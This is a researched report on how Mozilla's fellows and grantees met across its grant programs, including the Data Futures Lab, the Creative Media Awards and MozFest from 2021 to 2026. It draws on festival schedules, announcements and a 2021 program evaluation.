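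The Siegel case study is a better test because its interviews took place later. Forman valued having "a community of practice to connect with". Roger Fischer, who co-founded Posmo, a Swiss cooperative that shares data about people's travel, praised Mozilla's network and the exchange with other grantees. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media said the Lab had brought its license to a wider audience. Neither they nor Siegel mentioned a Mozilla Fellow. However, the study does describe formal mentoring and advice from Mozilla's experts, some of whom could have been fellows. Such short profiles could also easily leave out a few useful conversations.

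There are some signs of direct contact. Ruhaak appeared with the first three grantees at MozFest in March 2021, according to the festival program (Mozilla Festival, 2021). Signalboost also had help that spring with encrypting its users' phone numbers, but it came from a security engineer on Mozilla's staff.

Geurkink's work overlapped most with the Lab's 2023 cohort of five projects on data donation, in which people voluntarily share their data for research or another public purpose. Among them, Tidepool collected data from diabetes devices, and OONI had volunteers test which websites were blocked. Geurkink was reviewing data donation projects at the time and trying to build a community among the people who ran them, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy*. She also spoke for the program in Mozilla Foundation's *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced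 datasets for the public good* (2023).

Geurkink may have suggested the theme, since the Lab invited applications seven months after Mozilla announced her fellowship. But Ruhaak had planned to study a donation platform in 2019, and Mozilla was already collecting donated voice recordings and YouTube data. Posmo belonged to this cohort, so it is the most likely of the three grantees in Siegel's profiles to have worked with Geurkink. Its founders credited the Lab's guidance and fundraising sessions but did not mention her.

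### The Creative Media Awards

The Creative Media Awards supported games, films, websites and other works that help people understand and criticize AI. Mozilla ran the early rounds as part of the NetGain Partnership, which also included the Ford, Knight, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. Mozilla gave at least $1.1 million to 44 projects across five rounds on AI.

| Round | Theme | Projects | Money |
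|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unintended consequences of AI | 7 | $225,000 |
| 2019 | AI, media and truth | 8 | $200,000 |
| 2020–21 | AI and racial justice | 8 | $260,000 |
| 2022 | Data governance | 10 | $258,300 |
| 2023 | Responsible design | 11 | $15,000–$30,000 each |

Noah Levenson won $50,000, one of the two largest prizes in 2018, for *Stealing Ur Feelings*, an interactive film about software that tries to read emotions from people's faces. The film was meant to show how apps could secretly collect this information and how companies could use it to influence behavior.

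*In Event of Moon Disaster*, from the 2019 round, dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio made with AI. In 1969, President Nixon's staff prepared a speech in case the Apollo 11 astronauts could not return from the moon. Halsey Burgund, Francesca Panetta and their team created a deepfake of Nixon delivering it. They planned to show genuine coverage of the landing alongside false material and track which held viewers' attention longer, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Examining AI's Effect on Media and Truth*. The work had installation and online versions and won a special jury award at IDFA DocLab, the digital program of Amsterdam's documentary festival.

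Johann Diedrick's *Dark Matters*, from the following round, examined the recordings that companies use to train voice assistants. Diedrick displayed large speech datasets as a three-dimensional space, with empty areas where Black speech was missing. He added stories about how Black people speak and the pressure they face to change their speech so that the software understands them. Mozilla Foundation's *Announcing 8 Projects Examining AI's Relationship with Racial Justice* also included Stephanie Dinkins, who proposed a shared dataset that anyone could contribute to.

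### Fellows as judges and the joint round of 2022

Fellows helped select the winners, starting with the first of these rounds. In 2018, current and former fellows scored applications and discussed them with staff and outside experts, according to Mozilla's *Keeping AI Accountable with Science Fiction, Documentaries, and Doodles (Plus $225,000)*. They did this again in 2019, when earlier award winners joined the committee.

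The Lab took part in the 2022 round of the awards. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's latest Creative Media Awards will provide $250,000 to artists* (2021) invited proposals that would "reimagine the role of data in AI systems", with up to $30,000 for each. Fernando presented the theme on the Lab's behalf. Artists could also use Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of voice recordings.

At least three of the twelve judges were connected to the fellowship. Ruhaak was a current fellow, Kostas Stathoulopoulos had been an Open Science Fellow in 2019, and Kathleen Siminyu was about to become a fellow working on a Kiswahili dataset for Common Voice. Four others, Diedrick, Dinkins, Ahnjili Zhuparris and Neema Iyer, had received Creative Media Awards or led projects that did. The panel also included a MozFest staff member.

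The ten winners interpreted data governance broadly. In *Fix the Code*, teenagers design a social media platform and decide what personal data it collects and who owns it. Indigemoji, an Australian team, planned an online weather channel that would express ideas about the weather through Arrernte language and knowledge. *Solar Protocol* sends web traffic to whichever of its solar-powered servers is getting the most sun, which has more to do with energy than with control over data. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla is providing $258,300 to people and projects* (2022) does not show how much of the money came from the Lab. The Lab did not count these works among its own 20 projects, so it may have contributed little beyond the theme and Ruhaak's time.

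Fellows who served as judges had a real say in who received the awards. Otherwise, the awards were linked to the fellowship mainly through shared staff, themes and publicity. Mozilla's announcements of the five rounds include no example of a fellow advising an artist after the award, and the 2023 announcement does not mention fellows.

### People who moved between programs

Some award winners took on larger roles at Mozilla. Diedrick helped choose both the 2022 artists and the Technology Fund's first projects. One of those projects, Fair EVA, dealt with much the same subject as his *Dark Matters*, so he had relevant expertise as well as experience as a Mozilla grantee.

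Pollicy, the Ugandan organization Iyer founded, won a 2019 award for a game about how false news spreads in Africa. She then judged the 2022 round and became a Senior Fellow that year. She first planned to produce a guide to responsible data stewardship for African organizations, according to Mozilla Foundation's *New Fellows Start Work to Fuel Trustworthy AI Movement*. Data stewardship was also the Lab's subject, but the Lab did not list her among its fellows. Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* later listed her topic as online violence against women in Africa.

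Others returned for another grant. Alia ElKattan helped make a game about biased hiring software for the 2018 round and won again in 2023 with Lujain Ibrahim, for a game about how video apps choose what to show people. Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina received one of the Lab's last grants, in 2024, for a dataset of local stereotypes that people could use to test language models. The Argentine project that later joined Mozilla's Incubator closely resembles this one and may be the same project.

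## MozFest as a place where fellows presented and met other grantees

MozFest brought together people whom Mozilla otherwise funded and managed separately. The festival's schedules list the fellows and grantees who spoke, and occasionally show that they shared a session. Many participants thought the best connections began during the breaks, but the schedules don't record who talked then.

### How the festival works

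According to Mozilla Festival, Mozilla provides a basic structure and resources, and volunteers design and produce most of the festival. Anyone can propose a session. The festival's *Call for Proposals* for 2025 offered four formats and said that community members led over half the sessions. Talks end in a discussion, labs teach a practical skill, forums have participants work on a problem together, and installations include artworks and games that visitors can try. The festival also has debates between well-known speakers and showcases of new projects.

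The organizers group sessions into themed spaces. In 2023 these included "AI Cosmologies", "Autonomy & Governance" and "Utility of Transparency", alongside areas for young people, artists and funders. Because the organizers grouped sessions by subject rather than by funding source, a fellow and an awardee with similar interests had a fair chance of ending up in the same space.

MozFest took place online each March from 2021 to 2023. At the end of the 2023 festival, Mozilla announced an in-person event in Amsterdam that June (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). This was a MozFest House, a smaller regional edition. Another followed in Nairobi in September, where more than 200 people discussed trustworthy AI from an African perspective (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). Amsterdam hosted a House again in June 2024, and Mozilla scheduled one in Zambia for that November. Barcelona then hosted full-size festivals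 in 2025 and 2026.

### Fellows on the program, 2021 to 2023

Anouk Ruhaak, the fellow who designed data trusts, helped present the Data Futures Lab to the public at its official launch during the 2021 festival. Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Data Futures Lab Launch* (2021) lists her as a facilitator with J. Bob Alotta, who oversaw Mozilla's grant programs. Alotta was also a featured panelist, along with Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the Lab's funders. They planned to explain data stewardship to festivalgoers and discuss what the Lab hoped to do and what might go wrong. The listing includes no grantees, but Ruhaak appeared with the Lab's first three at the same festival.

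Richard Whitt, another of the Lab's fellows, took part in the Science Fair, an online version of the fairs held in American elementary schools. Exhibitors showed a product or an idea, and visitors could ask questions and give feedback. Whitt's exhibit, Deeper Edge, was a concept for a personal digital fiduciary with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Cansu Safak of Worker Info Exchange, the Lab grantee that helps workers obtain their data, also exhibited. Ben Moskowitz presented an "authorized agent" that could ask companies to show or delete a consumer's data.

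All three projects would let someone else exercise a person's data rights, so the exhibitors had good reason to discuss their work with each other. Temi Popo, who led Mozilla's work with AI developers, wrote in the Mozilla Foundation (2021) account that the exhibitors received feedback, but Popo did not describe it.

Two Senior Fellows spoke on March 20, 2023, the first day of that year's festival. Mozilla Festival's *MozFest Virtual 2023 & MozFest House* (2023) lists Abeba Birhane in a session on standards, labels and classifications in algorithmic auditing. Seventeen days earlier, Mozilla had announced the Technology Fund's eight audit projects, whose theme Birhane had helped choose. Several of those teams would have found the session useful, though the schedule does not show who attended.

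Kristophina (Kiito) Shilongo's session, "AI We Can Trust: Policy and Practice in Africa", came from a fellowship project on how African governments make AI policy. Shilongo wanted the public to help write and evaluate those policies. According to the Mozilla Foundation, she told the festival that people should also have a say in how others govern their data. She was urging governments to legislate soon so that Africans would write their own rules instead of importing them from the United States or the European Union.

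Later the same day, the Data Futures Lab held a session with Arturo Filastò of OONI, one of its grantees. That day's program included two fellows and a grantee, each in a different session. Anyone can propose a session, so a fellow's name on the schedule does not prove that Mozilla arranged the appearance or introduced the fellow to grantees.

### Events for people from every program

Some festival events were meant to bring the programs together. In March 2021, Simply Secure and the Mozilla Foundation planned a workshop where festivalgoers could respond to early findings from the evaluation of fellowships and awards. The facilitators included Hanan Elmasu, who directed the department, and Georgia Bullen, who ran Simply Secure. Mozilla Festival's *Fellowships & Awards Evaluation Community Workshop* (2021) said their comments would contribute to the final version of the evaluation, which Mozilla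 published seven months later.

The Lab also showcased four grantee projects from the region at an Amsterdam edition of MozFest House, which had more than 90 sessions, workshops and art experiences, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The showcase gave grantees an audience beyond their own cohort, but it covered only one program.

Alumni events had a wider reach, because Mozilla counted both past fellows and past awardees as alumni. The evaluation had found that they wanted to stay in touch, and in July 2022 Mozilla hired Hailey Froese as its first program officer for alumni engagement. MozillaWiki's *Alumni* lists several plans for 2023:

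- At the online festival in March, Froese would ask alumni what they wanted from the new program.
- The next day, all current and former fellows and awardees could join an online social.
- Alumni could attend MozFest House Amsterdam free of charge in June.
- Those in East and Southern Africa could meet for half a day before the Nairobi House in September.

The March social is the clearest example of Mozilla using the festival to introduce fellows and awardees to each other. The free tickets helped people far from Amsterdam less, because they still had to pay for travel unless they had other support.

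### The volunteers in the working groups

Many of the people who presented AI projects at MozFest were members of the festival's Trustworthy AI Working Groups, not fellows or awardees. Volunteers in these groups met online throughout the year to develop their own projects. Mozilla started the groups in 2020 for people who build AI, and added a second stream in 2021 for activists, artists, journalists and researchers. The builders' group grew to more than 400 members, according to MozillaWiki's *Working Groups*.

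At a hackathon during the 2021 festival, one team tested draft design principles for teaching machine learning, and another examined the surveillance of nannies and housekeepers. A member of the first team said MozFest had been "a great milestone for us to work towards". A dozen working group projects were due to appear the following year, including an open discussion of AI governance in Africa. The discussion was a volunteer project with no stated connection to Shilongo's fellowship, although the subject was similar.

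The groups gave some volunteers a route to funding. Two of the Technology Fund's first five awards went to projects that came out of the groups (Mozilla Foundation, 2022). Algowritten came from the first cohort and Fair EVA from the second, and both teams were to present at the 2022 festival.

Volunteers went on to receive Mozilla's money, which is a firmer link between MozFest and a grant program than any of the fellows' appearances. The working groups may have mattered more than the festival itself, since the volunteers had months to develop their ideas before applying and Mozilla's staff already knew the projects.

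The groups were still active in 2023, when three teams planned to show prototypes at a Mozilla Festival demo day. One team had designed Kwanele, an app for women and children to report gender-based violence and get help in an emergency.

### What the 2021 evaluation found

Fellows and awardees told the evaluators that conferences were excellent opportunities and singled out MozFest for networking and exposure. Many said their most important connections came from unstructured, spontaneous time. Superbloom's *Mozilla Fellows and Awards Program Timeline* lists attending and presenting at events such as MozFest among the main benefits of being funded, along with the cohort experience and good relationships with staff.

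Superbloom's *Alumni Network and Community Building* (2021) reports that 74.4% of survey respondents were still in touch in some way with other fellows and awardees. This could include respondents in touch with only one friend from their own cohort, so the figure does not measure contact between programs or how many people had met at MozFest.

The number of people who answered the question is also unclear. The survey's other published percentages on alumni fit the 62 fellows and awardees who took part, but no whole number out of 62 gives 74.4%, so some respondents probably skipped the question. Mozilla's contact details had gaps, so the survey may also have missed people who had lost touch with Mozilla, which would make the figure too high.

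Respondents wanted more chances to meet. Almost three-quarters (72.6%) wanted a possible alumni network to offer events, while 48.4% wanted networking or mentorship. Several interviewees warned against anything that took much effort, such as another regular video call. Awardees felt less attached to Mozilla's informal network, which suggests that MozFest had not fully made up for the separation between programs.

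Participants who did not know what their peers were doing regretted that their program set aside no time for sharing projects. MozFest could help only if they attended and found the right people.

Travel was also impossible for some. People with families or mortgages already considered a fellowship financially risky, and conferences took time from projects that might last only ten months. Moving MozFest online removed the need to travel, but participants during the pandemic missed meeting in person. Some said they would have been happy to spend more time in online meetings to make up for it.

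### Barcelona in 2025

MozFest took place at Poble Espanyol, an open-air museum in Barcelona, from November 7 to 9, 2025. Mozilla Festival's *Explore the Schedule* (2025) advertised more than 270 sessions in six tracks, and a community ticket cost €45. Computer Says Maybe (2025), a technology podcast, called it "the biggest Mozfest we've had in years", though this was partly an insider's view because its host, Alix Dunn, had moderated three panels there.

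At least two current fellows were on the program. Louis Barclay, who described himself as a Senior Fellow, led a lab in which ten groups would invent satirical technology products or laws and present them as if they were serious. He and Nitya Kuthiala also brought The Box, a joke "anti-deepfake wearable" that hides the wearer's face from cameras and replaces it with an avatar. The device was meant to draw attention to sexual deepfakes of women.

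Paz Peña planned a 15-minute presentation of her research on AI data centers in Latin America. Participants would then discuss in groups what a community can do when a company announces a data center nearby, including how to get information about its water and energy use. The Mozilla Foundation's *People-powered action* lists both Barclay and Peña in the 2025 cohort. Its list is longer than the one on the Foundation's main fellowship page, which has eleven names.

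Former fellows and awardees also came back to MozFest. Brandi Geurkink, who had studied data donation as a Senior Fellow, joined a panel on the information that large platforms should make public. Alia ElKattan, whose game about biased hiring software had been at MozFest in 2018, returned with a forum on the values built into language models.

One panel on representative data for AI included people from two grant programs. Keoni Mahelona represented Te Hiku Media, a Data Futures Lab grantee. Johann Diedrick, who had won a Creative Media Award, represented the Mozilla Data Collective. They would have been useful contacts for each other, though by then they appeared as experts rather than as members of a Mozilla cohort.

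Mozilla also planned a contest for current grantees at the *Fireside Chat on Openness and Philanthropy + Mozilla Grantee Showcase*. Grantees working on environmental justice, data stewardship and trustworthy AI would pitch their projects, and the audience would choose a winner. These subjects had belonged to separate programs, so grantees in the contest could at least hear about each other's work. The listed speakers, none of them a current fellow, were Dunn, Ellie Bertani, executive director Nabiha Syed and Mehan Jayasuriya, who had run the Technology Fund.

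AI was a major subject at the Mozilla Festival but did not dominate it. In a sample of 56 sessions from the program, about a quarter dealt mainly with AI, from hands-on attempts to break a model's safeguards to a memorial for the people who label training data. Other sessions covered encrypted messaging, humanitarian aid and local electronics, and one used cookie decorating to discuss rushed software.

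Attendees' reports describe both formal and informal meetings. Common Crawl (2026), a nonprofit that provides an open archive of web pages, described a workshop the day before the festival on the shortage of usable data for open source AI. *MozFest 2025* (2025), from the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, called the event "mostly good" but with moments of "rupture". It also described the enjoyment of seeing old friends and making new ones.

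### Barcelona in October 2026

The next festival took place from October 28 to 30, 2026, at Fabra i Coats, a former textile factory. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2026* lists 109 sessions, down from more than 270 in 2025. The drop may overstate how much the festival shrank, because the 2025 total included installations and the 2026 site listed art and booths separately.

AI was prominent again. Mozilla Foundation's *Developers Wilding* describes a track for software developers on running open source AI and on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Three of the first 13 sessions on the schedule had AI in their titles, close to the proportion in the 2025 sample. One was meant to teach participants to attack an AI system and then defend it. The executive director of the Tor Project, which develops tools for private browsing, was due to join a panel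 on community-owned AI.

Belshaw (2026), in *What I learned at MozFest 2026*, described a presentation by OpenMined, a group that builds privacy technology, which showed three open models working together to beat a leading commercial model at half the cost. He enjoyed the sessions but preferred the conversations in the "corridors". Fellows and awardees had told the evaluators much the same five years earlier. Belshaw had also attended a Mozilla alumni gathering in Toronto that month, but he did not say whether it was for former staff or for people Mozilla had funded.

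No current fellow is confirmed as a speaker at MozFest in 2026, but some speakers could have been fellows, since that year's fellowship appointments are still unconfirmed. The Mozilla Foundation expects fellows to present at "major technology conferences" but does not specifically require them to appear at MozFest.
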